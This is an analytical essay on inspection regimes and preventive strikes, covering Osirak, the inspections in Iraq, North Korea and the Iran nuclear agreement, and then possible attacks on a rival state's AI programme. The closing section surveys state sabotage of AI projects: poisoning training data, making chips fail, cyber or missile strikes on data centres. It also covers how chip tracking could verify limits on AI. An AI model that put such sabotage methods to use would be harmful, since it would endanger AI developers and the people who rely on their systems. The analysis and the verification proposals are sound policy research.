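Israel bombed the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 and published its reasons the next day. The government said it feared an Iraqi bomb, and argued that the reactor would start operating within weeks or months, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin, who faced an election at the end of the month, said that Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction. At the Security Council, Israel claimed self-defence and argued that safeguards would not stop Iraq.

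Israel had good reason to suspect Iraq's intentions. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that in 1975 Saddam Hussein publicly described the reactor purchase from France as "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Iraq had first asked for a reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France refused and supplied a research reactor much less suited to making weapons.

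The CIA estimated that Osirak could have produced about one kilogram of plutonium a year, the Iraqis about two, the French four and the Israelis eight. Even the most compact bomb design needs about five kilograms. At the CIA's rate, Iraq would have had to run the reactor for roughly five years without being detected to make enough for one bomb.

If Iraq had tried to make plutonium for a weapon at Osirak, someone probably would have noticed. Reiter reports that making enough for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there continuously and filed daily reports. IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks and would probably have installed cameras. Secret production would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could cut off. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, doubted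 that the safeguards would work, and critics pointed out that Iraq had kept inspectors out for several months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. But some French technicians stayed during that time, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

On 19 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. The Council also declared Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under safeguards, but it imposed no sanctions. Israel neither paid compensation nor opened its facilities. The United States voted for the resolution and held back some fighter aircraft that Israel had ordered, but released them that August.

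Missing information was only a small part of the problem. Israel knew where the reactor was, who had built it and roughly what it could do. Better safeguards might have narrowed the disagreement about whether Iraq could cheat unnoticed. But if inspectors had caught Iraq cheating in, say, 1985, the reactor would have been operating, and Israel could no longer have bombed it without endangering the people of Baghdad. Iraq could also have expelled the inspectors, or left the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice. The best available answer to Iklé's question of what follows detection was that France could cut off the reactor's fuel, but Israel did not want to depend on France. The safeguards reassured the IAEA and the French government, but Israel was a more likely target of an Iraqi bomb than either.

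The raid seems to have made Saddam more determined. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist he had imprisoned, to work on the programme, which Jafar later ran. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, and moved to secret sites. Jafar persuaded Saddam to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Throughout the 1980s IAEA inspectors checked the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq tried to enrich uranium at undeclared sites. The raid thus left Israel knowing less about the Iraqi programme than before.

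Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the 1981 raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build a bomb to December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom other insiders accused of lying or exaggerating. Iraq's interest in a weapon before the raid was real but, in Braut-Hegghammer's judgement, "inconsistent at best" (quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*).

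The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, as its defenders stress. They also point out that Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had one by then even without the raid, because it had not solved other problems, such as making the explosive lenses that compress the core. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an undamaged reactor, especially since he was already at war with Iran. There is good evidence that he spent more on the bomb after the raid, but weaker evidence that the raid brought him closer to having one.

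### Inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 1998

After the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA would handle the nuclear programme, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would handle the rest. Once Iraq had disarmed, the Council would lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports. Chayes and Chayes note that the Council insisted on Iraq's formal acceptance of these terms even though Iraq had just lost the war.

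Inspectors disarmed Iraq more than the coalition's bombing had, even though Iraq obstructed them. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while an inspection team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. That September another team was surrounded for four days in a Baghdad car park because it refused to hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all of Iraq's known weapons-usable nuclear material. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

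Iraq also hid a great deal. Inspectors traced its imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and their questioning led it to admit in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, as the managerial model would predict. It revealed much more the next month, but this was because Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, had defected to Jordan after a family quarrel. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. American officials had seen Iraq deceive inspectors for years and assumed that it was still doing so.

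The worst disputes concerned Saddam's palaces and his Special Security Office. The inspectors had good reason to want access to both, because the palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the office had helped conceal the banned programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the office protected him, while the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to contact plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether a new request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Nearly all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved such sites.

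The United States also weakened Iraq's incentive to comply. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. That November President Bill Clinton said sanctions would last as long as Saddam did. Both sides had a commitment problem, because Iraq could not prove that it would never rearm and the United States would not promise to lift sanctions in return for disarmament.

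Inspection did postpone an attack. In February 1998 the United States and Britain were preparing to bomb Iraq over access to the palaces. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and negotiated an agreement that let inspectors visit eight presidential sites with diplomats present. The visits went ahead, and the two governments held off. In November Iraq agreed to resume cooperation, and Clinton called off another attack after the aircraft had taken off. A month later UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still obstructing its work. The inspectors left, and American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. Some of the bombs hit buildings belonging to the organisations that protected Saddam. In each earlier crisis Iraq had offered access under an immediate threat of force, so the episode supports Debs and Monteiro's account better than one based on persuasion alone.

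### The return of the inspectors

Iraq let no UN weapons inspectors back for almost four years, apart from routine IAEA checks of its remaining declared nuclear material. Inspectors resumed work under Resolution 1441 in late November 2002, as American troops gathered in the Gulf. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA. By March UNMOVIC had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, including the palaces. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but it did find that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under supervision.

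On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Blix reported growing Iraqi cooperation but said that answering the important questions that remained would take months, rather than weeks or years. Thirteen days later the United States and its allies invaded. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active programme to build a nuclear weapon.

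Debs and Monteiro use the invasion of Iraq as their main illustration, and much of it fits their argument. The United States was strong enough to win a preventive war quickly, had no conclusive evidence and attacked a country that was not building the weapons it feared. Coe and Vaynman point out that American intelligence agencies had based their conclusions largely on presumption. The agencies thought Iraq was skilled at concealment, so they did not expect to see direct evidence. An inspector's failure to find a weapon could hardly change the mind of someone who took it as a sign that Iraq had hidden the weapon well.

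But a government that mainly lacked information should have welcomed a few more months of inspection. Keeping an army ready was expensive, but far less so than an occupation. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objects to Debs and Monteiro's account on similar grounds, arguing that the Bush administration ignored credible steps Saddam took to reopen negotiations shortly before the war. Regime change had been official American policy since 1998, and no inspection report could have achieved it.

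Coe and Vaynman believe that sufficiently intrusive and permanent inspections would have satisfied the United States. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country at modest cost, as evidence that such inspections were feasible. This comparison is weak because the group worked after the invasion, when there was no longer a regime to protect. It is also unclear whether Washington would have trusted UN inspectors as much as its own. Coe and Vaynman explain more convincingly why Iraq resisted inspections in the 1990s and how American officials misread that resistance as proof of hidden weapons.

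The inspections reassured several members of the Security Council, including France, Germany and Russia, which argued for continuing them, but all three already doubted the case for war and had no plans to attack. Blair's office confirmed further Iraqi breaches before the inspectors had finished. The United States also feared what Iraq would do once the pressure eased, and a report clearing Iraq in 2003 would not have removed that fear. Saddam still had his scientists and, as the Iraq Survey Group later concluded, intended to rearm when he could.

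### North Korea in 1994 and 1999

North Korea provides the best evidence that inspection can help avert an attack. In the spring of 1994 it removed about 8,000 fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several bombs, from its reactor at Yongbyon, and would not let the IAEA take the measurements it needed to work out the reactor's history. The Pentagon prepared plans to bomb the site. In June former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung agreed to freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay. They remained at Yongbyon under the agreement that followed in October, and without them the United States could not have been sure that North Korea was leaving the rods alone.

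In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ni, and members of Congress threatened to stop funding the 1994 agreement. After negotiations in which the United States promised more food aid, an American team visited in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels that were unsuitable for a reactor. The problem in this case was missing information, which the inspection supplied. The visit prevented a false alarm from destroying the agreement that had ended the earlier crisis, although the United States was not close to attacking.

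Fear of the consequences also restrained the United States. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and Reiter quotes the American general Gary Luck as saying that after a raid like Israel's, "they will be coming south". When North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and restarted the reactor, the United States still did not attack. At the time, it was preparing to invade Iraq, where inspectors were working.

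## What did the Iran nuclear agreement show?

The Iran nuclear agreement comes closer than any other recent case to testing the managerial model against deliberate force. Iran negotiated the limits on its nuclear programme, whereas UN inspectors in Iraq worked under terms that the Security Council had dictated after a war. Iran kept to the limits for more than three years. After the United States left the agreement, Iran stopped observing it in stages, and Israel and the United States eventually bombed sites that inspectors had been visiting.

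### How the 2015 agreement worked

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The agreement dealt mainly with enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium is less than 1 per cent uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors is a few per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent.

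Under the agreement, for fifteen years Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. For ten years it could use only 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, all of its oldest type. It also had to stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and disable the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

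Iran also accepted more reporting and inspection. It agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors visit places a state has not declared as nuclear sites, and to tell the agency about any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. Inspectors also monitored its uranium mills and centrifuge workshops, so Iran would have needed secret suppliers for a secret enrichment plant. The Security Council asked the IAEA for regular updates and an immediate report of any serious concern in Resolution 2231 (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). This work and the Additional Protocol inspections cost the agency about €10.4 million a year, according to the IAEA (2025).

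A Joint Commission of the seven states and the EU handled disputes. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days on access to a suspicious site, the commission had seven days to decide, by at least five of its eight votes. Iran then had three days to comply. The five Western members could therefore outvote Iran, China and Russia. For other complaints, the commission had 15 days to resolve them and foreign ministers had another 15. A three-member panel could also give an opinion, which the commission then had five days to consider.

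Up to this point, the procedure was close to what the Chayeses recommended. But a party that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the old UN sanctions lifted. If it adopted none, the sanctions returned automatically, which was known as the "snapback". Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

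The agreement combined management with a credible penalty, much as the WTO did, and rewarded Iran by lifting sanctions. The penalty applied only to Iran. If another party restored its sanctions, Iran's main remedy was to stop observing the limits on its nuclear program. The Obama administration treated the agreement as a political commitment and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, which made it easier for a later president to leave.

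### Compliance and the American withdrawal

In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required first steps, including shipping about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and the other parties lifted sanctions. The agency then regularly reported that Iran was within its limits, apart from small lapses. Twice in 2016 Iran held slightly more than 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use. The agreement gave that figure as an estimate of Iran's needs, so it was debatable whether it was a strict limit. Iran shipped the excess abroad. In January 2017 the Joint Commission agreed that enriched uranium stuck in the pipes of one plant was unrecoverable and need not count towards the limit. The parties resolved these minor problems of wording and technique by talking, though critics in Washington thought the commission too lenient.

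President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and began to restore American sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The IAEA confirmed the next day that Iran was still carrying out its commitments. Ambiguity, incapacity and time lag do not explain the withdrawal. The administration knew what the United States had promised and could easily have kept the sanctions lifted, but it thought the agreement was a bad deal. The objection about expiry concerned a commitment problem, because even good inspections in 2018 could not show what Iran would do in 2031.

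### Iran's response

Iran stayed within its limits for another year while European governments tried, with little success, to keep some trade going. From May 2019 it announced a new breach about every sixty days. In July it exceeded its stockpile limit and enriched uranium to 4.5 per cent. It resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and in January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuges. Iranian officials cited a clause that let Iran stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned, and said they would reverse the steps once Iran received the promised benefits.

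Iran chose these breaches and wanted others to see them. Inspectors confirmed each step, so transparency worked as intended, but it did not deter the breaches. The strategy resembled the punishment scheme in Downs and colleagues, except that Iran dropped its commitments in stages. It failed to bring the United States back into the agreement, and Washington added further sanctions.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the dispute procedure in January 2020, then extended its deadlines and did not take the dispute to the Security Council. The United States tried to trigger the snapback that August, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the claim. The resolution was arguably ambiguous on this point, but American officials had decided to restore the sanctions before they relied on that reading.

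In December 2020, days after the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated, Iran passed a law requiring further breaches of the agreement. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. Iran's breaches continued even though President Biden wanted to revive the agreement, and his talks with Iran had failed by late 2022. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave the agreement again, which Biden could not give.

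### The Board's finding and the attacks of June 2025

The IAEA was also investigating traces of uranium at several places Iran had never declared. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA's Board of Governors Finds Iran Isn't Complying with Nuclear Obligations* reports that Western officials suspected the traces came from a secret weapons programme that had ended in 2003. On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-member Board found by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate fully since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Six years was ample time to answer the agency's questions, and Iran has capable nuclear scientists, so it most likely chose to withhold the answers.

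Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning and the IAEA cancelled the visit. American and Iranian negotiators had scheduled another round of talks for 15 June. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

The Board's finding probably did not cause the attack, since Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. Neither attacking government acted because it found a treaty unclear or lacked the means to comply. Both had argued for years over what to do about the programme, and they chose when to attack.

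### Were the 2025 attacks lawful?

Israel claimed self-defence against an existential threat. It argued that Iran was close to being able to build a bomb and that this was the last opportunity to stop it. It also described the operation as part of an ongoing armed conflict, in which Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024 and backed Hezbollah and other armed groups. The United States told the Security Council on 27 June that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel and had aimed to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity and remove the threat of a nuclear weapon.

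Under the first argument, the attack was lawful only if an "imminent" attack is defined broadly. A state that has enriched uranium still has to build a weapon and decide to use it. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence testified that Iran was not building one, and the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. Supporters reply that Israel could not safely wait for proof, because the final steps might take place in a small hidden workshop. This is a serious military argument, but a strike made for that reason is preventive rather than a response to an imminent attack.

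The argument that Israel and Iran were already in conflict avoids the question of imminence, but Iran's last direct missile attack on Israel had come eight months earlier, and Israel had already retaliated for it. If old exchanges of fire gave a state a continuing right to attack, Article 2(4) would do little to protect countries with a history of clashes from each other. Israel's case is stronger if Iran directed the groups still attacking Israel, although a group's attack does not automatically justify bombing its sponsor's nuclear plants.

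Grossi, the head of the IAEA, also reminded the Board that the agency's members had earlier passed resolutions treating any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The dispute was partly about whether Iran's facilities were purely peaceful.

### Snapback

Inspectors left Iran for safety reasons by the end of June 2025. A law suspending cooperation with the IAEA took effect on 2 July. Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

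The three European governments notified the Security Council on 28 August that Iran was in serious breach. They offered to delay the snapback if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, including at bombed sites. The Europeans did not think this was enough. Their right to trigger the snapback expired on 18 October, so they could not wait long to see whether Iran would carry out the agreement.

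Only four Council members voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted, and the old resolutions applied again from 28 September. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that Iran rejected this as "null and void". Russia and China took the same view. The procedure had worked as its drafters intended, but the threat was much weaker by then. American sanctions already covered Iran's oil and banks, and China, Iran's main oil customer, did not recognise the restored UN measures.

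The penalty also made inspection harder. Iran soon called the Cairo agreement void and took no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Inspectors still made ten visits to undamaged facilities in October and November. On 20 November the Board demanded more information, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

### The war of 2026

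American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. The second round ended without a deal, although the mediator reported progress, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The IAEA expected technical discussions to start in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

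The stated aims now went beyond nuclear weapons. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* reports that Trump presented regime change as a goal, while Netanyahu spoke of removing an existential threat posed by the Iranian regime. It argues that the attack was plainly illegal because the Council had not authorised it and Iran was negotiating rather than attacking. It adds that Article 2(4) rules out changing a government by force.

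Its case on self-defence is strong, but it relies partly on the American intelligence testimony of March 2025, which was almost a year old by February 2026. By then the IAEA could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was, and satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of it. That made suspicion more reasonable than in June 2025, but it did not show that Iran was about to attack anyone. Australia nevertheless supported the operation as a way to keep Iran from getting a bomb. Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the attack was lawful.

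On 17 June 2026 Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the Islamabad memorandum. According to Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), it declared the war over, required Iran to open the Strait of Hormuz and the United States to lift its naval blockade, and began 60 days of nuclear talks. Each side promised not to use or threaten force against the other. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* reports that Iran would at least dilute its highly enriched uranium at home under IAEA supervision, and that the United States would eventually end all sanctions. According to Fortune (2026), the memorandum left limits on enrichment for later and froze the nuclear programme in the meantime.

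The truce lasted about three weeks. In early July, the United States bombed Iran in retaliation for Iranian attacks on commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz (ABC News, *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*, 2026). Trump called the accord "over". Naharnet's *US reports 'wave of strikes' on Iran as war returns* (2026) reports that by 15 July the blockade was back and the two countries were at war again. Iran then accused Washington of repeated violations and suspended its own commitments (Pakistan Today, *Khamenei Says US Violated Islamabad MoU as Strikes Escalate*, 2026). The two governments may have understood the terms for the strait differently, but Iran decided to fire on ships and the United States decided to bomb Iran.

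### Why the inspectors cannot return

After the first war, inspectors gradually regained access to every undamaged nuclear facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction. After the second, they could visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists what the agency no longer knows, including the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, how many centrifuges it has and whether it has stopped enriching.

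The last estimate, for 13 June 2025, is that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, almost fifty times the 2015 limit. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. The 440.9 kg contained at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is consistent with Grossi's warning, quoted in CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs. Grossi added that this did not mean Iran had one. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect a diversion within a month.

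Iran has a legal argument for refusing access. Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, says in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the attacks made safe access "materially impossible", and cites the rules on impossibility and fundamental change of circumstances in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Najafi also points out that the agency itself withdrew its inspectors because of the danger. This is the defence of incapacity that Chayes and Chayes describe, though unusually, other states' bombs caused the incapacity.

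The argument is reasonable for a collapsed tunnel or days of active bombing, but it does not cover all of Iran's conduct. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the new Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, so no one would have had to enter a damaged site. Iran did not take up the offer, and it has not supplied a written account of its uranium. Najafi's claim that Iran never suspended its obligations is also hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025. International courts apply both treaty rules strictly, and in 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of them to justify abandoning a dam project with Slovakia.

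Iran's security argument explains more. In November 2026 it told IAEA members that it had no solid guarantee that inspection data would not be used for further attacks, since the United States sits on the agency's Board and would receive the information. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that Iran also cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. A written report could be as dangerous as a visit if it revealed where the uranium was. Coe and Vaynman describe the same fear in Iraq, and Iran has more reason to fear this because two nuclear-armed states have already bombed its facilities.

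But a government hiding material for a weapon would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart without the inspections Iran refuses. Iran has also used access to bargain for sanctions relief, which fear alone does not explain. A week after the June memorandum, Grossi said inspections would take place, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said access to bombed sites would have to wait for a final agreement and practical steps to lift sanctions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

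In June 2026 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because it had not provided the required access and reports. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council met on 27 October, but China and Russia can veto new sanctions, so the referral has had little practical effect.

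On 13 November the IAEA reported that it still did not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency suggested that Iran start with gradual technical measures to let inspectors return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). At the Board meeting the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle remained. The talks were deadlocked, and speculation about new attacks was growing.

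### Two readings of the record

Supporters of the managerial model can argue that it worked until the United States abandoned the agreement. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, accepted unusually close inspection and settled small disputes in committee. It stayed within the limits for more than a year after the American withdrawal. Even in June 2025, after years of breaches, inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. They lost track of this stockpile only after the bombing, much as Israel learned less about Iraq's programme after the Osirak raid.

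The other reading is that the agreement depended on coercion from the start. Iran accepted the limits after sanctions had cut its oil exports by about half and while Israel and the United States were openly discussing air strikes. The agreement itself contained an automatic penalty. Critics of the agreement can add that Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent when it no longer expected an attack, and that bombing destroyed or badly damaged plants that years of diplomacy had left standing. Iranian officials have said the damage stopped enrichment.

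Pressure probably helped produce the 2015 agreement, but more pressure did not preserve it. After 2018 Iran faced American sanctions whether or not it complied, so the sanctions gave it little reason to stay within the limits. The United States had made a similar mistake with its sanctions on Iraq in 1997. Military attacks set back Iran's enrichment, but they probably did not destroy its highly enriched uranium, and they made Iran less willing to say where the uranium was.

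The enforcement model explains the American withdrawal better than the managerial model does, because the United States expected to lose little by leaving and no other party could impose a serious penalty on it. But threatening Iran with force would not have fixed this lack of enforcement against the strongest party. No one can know how Iran would have behaved as the agreement ran out. The cap on centrifuges would have ended in January 2026, and the limits on enrichment and the stockpile in January 2031.

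## What does the model imply for a strike on a rival's AI program?

As far as outsiders know, no state has yet attacked another's data centres to stop it from building more capable AI, but some strategists expect governments to consider it. The best-known argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

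### The argument for sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival can control the result. If the rival loses control, everyone may be in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that let it dictate to other states, for example by locating every missile submarine. The change could also come quickly. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. Such a large, rapid shift in power would create a commitment problem.

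Hendrycks and colleagues expect a worried state to begin with spying and then turn to covert sabotage. A hacker or an insider could corrupt the data used to train a system, or make its chips fail more often, so that the finished system performed badly. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would come next, and then missiles, although they think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Defence would be difficult because burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still reach it.

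Hendrycks and colleagues argue that neither side would dare to try for dominance, since each could wreck the other's project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development with reasoning close to that of the enforcement model: "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

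Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They point out that each government would have to see its rival's projects and be able to sabotage them, so security would have to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a system but poor enough to let foreign spies in. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI may improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage becomes impractical. If projects could also resist cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

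The nuclear comparison has another weakness. A government retaliates after a nuclear attack, when there is little doubt that it happened, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the rival finishes, when nobody outside knows how close the project is or whether it would work. Debs and Monteiro expect states to attack on suspicion in that situation. Unlike the strike in the earlier worked example, bombing a data centre would also leave a nuclear-armed victim just as able to retaliate. The threat to bomb is therefore less believable against China or the United States than against a small country with one large data centre.

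### The Charter and the three causes of breach

A treaty limiting AI development would give rivals a more specific rule to argue about, but in 2026 such limits were still proposals. MIRI published a full draft treaty in November 2025, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concedes that the political will for it did not yet exist. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) still treated such an agreement as hypothetical in July 2026. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no limit on how capable a system may be and excludes national defence. For states that have accepted no such limit, the main rule is the UN Charter's ban on force.

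Some of the ambiguity about that rule is real. Harold Koh, as the State Department's Legal Adviser, said in 2012 that a cyber operation would probably count as force if it directly caused death, injury or significant destruction. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, had wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges a few years earlier. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, treats this as a use of force but records disagreement among its lawyers over whether it was an armed attack. By the same reasoning, a worm that made a rival's chips overheat and burn would probably be force. Corrupting a training run so that the finished system performed badly would destroy nothing physical, and governments have no common view of such cases. France said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating a cyber operation without physical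 effects as force.

It is much harder to argue that an AI project is itself an armed attack. Training a system is not a use of force, and in Nicaragua v. United States the court held that even arming rebels was not an armed attack. The attacker would have to justify a preventive strike by arguing that an attack would follow once the system was ready and that this was the last chance to stop it, much as Israel argued about Iran in 2025. The fear that a rival will lose control of its system fits Article 51 even less well, because an accident is not an attack. A state facing a grave danger can sometimes plead necessity for breaking an obligation, but the UN's International Law Commission does not allow that plea for breaches of the most fundamental rules, including the ban on aggression.

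If the United States claimed the right to bomb China's most advanced AI project, China would have at least as good a claim against American ones, since Finke puts American models about seven months ahead. Few officials in Washington would accept China's claim, so the American one would not look like honest doubt about the law. Leaders who order a missile strike on a building in another country know that they are using force, but an agreement on which cyber operations count as force could still be useful, because it might keep a government from mistaking sabotage for the start of a war.

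Capacity matters mainly for the state that hosts the project. Companies run many of the most advanced AI projects, so a government's ability to comply with a limit depends on its control over private laboratories. It may not know what a company is training, or may have no staff who could find out. The problem is manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, and other states could lend inspectors and expertise. Without such help, a rival might argue that the host was unable or unwilling to control its companies, as the United States argued about Syria and the Islamic State group.

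Time lag takes an unusual form here because the rules can fall behind the technology. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, after four years a project could match a system that originally needed 81 times as much computing. A government might keep strictly to an old limit while its companies built something far more dangerous than the negotiators had in mind.

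These causes could explain why a country hosted a dangerous project, but not another government's considered decision to bomb it.

### Checking limits on AI

The managerial model is more useful before anyone plans a strike, provided that states first agree on limits. A cap on the computing used to train a system would limit a quantity, as the Montreal Protocol did, so the same remedies could apply.

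*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips through the few companies that make them, because secret data centres may be hard to find. This resembles the rule on separate ballast tanks for oil tankers. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They could then compare a centre's records with the total time its chips had been running, and repeat part of the recorded work to check the results. If the records accounted for nearly all of that time, too little would remain for a large secret training run.

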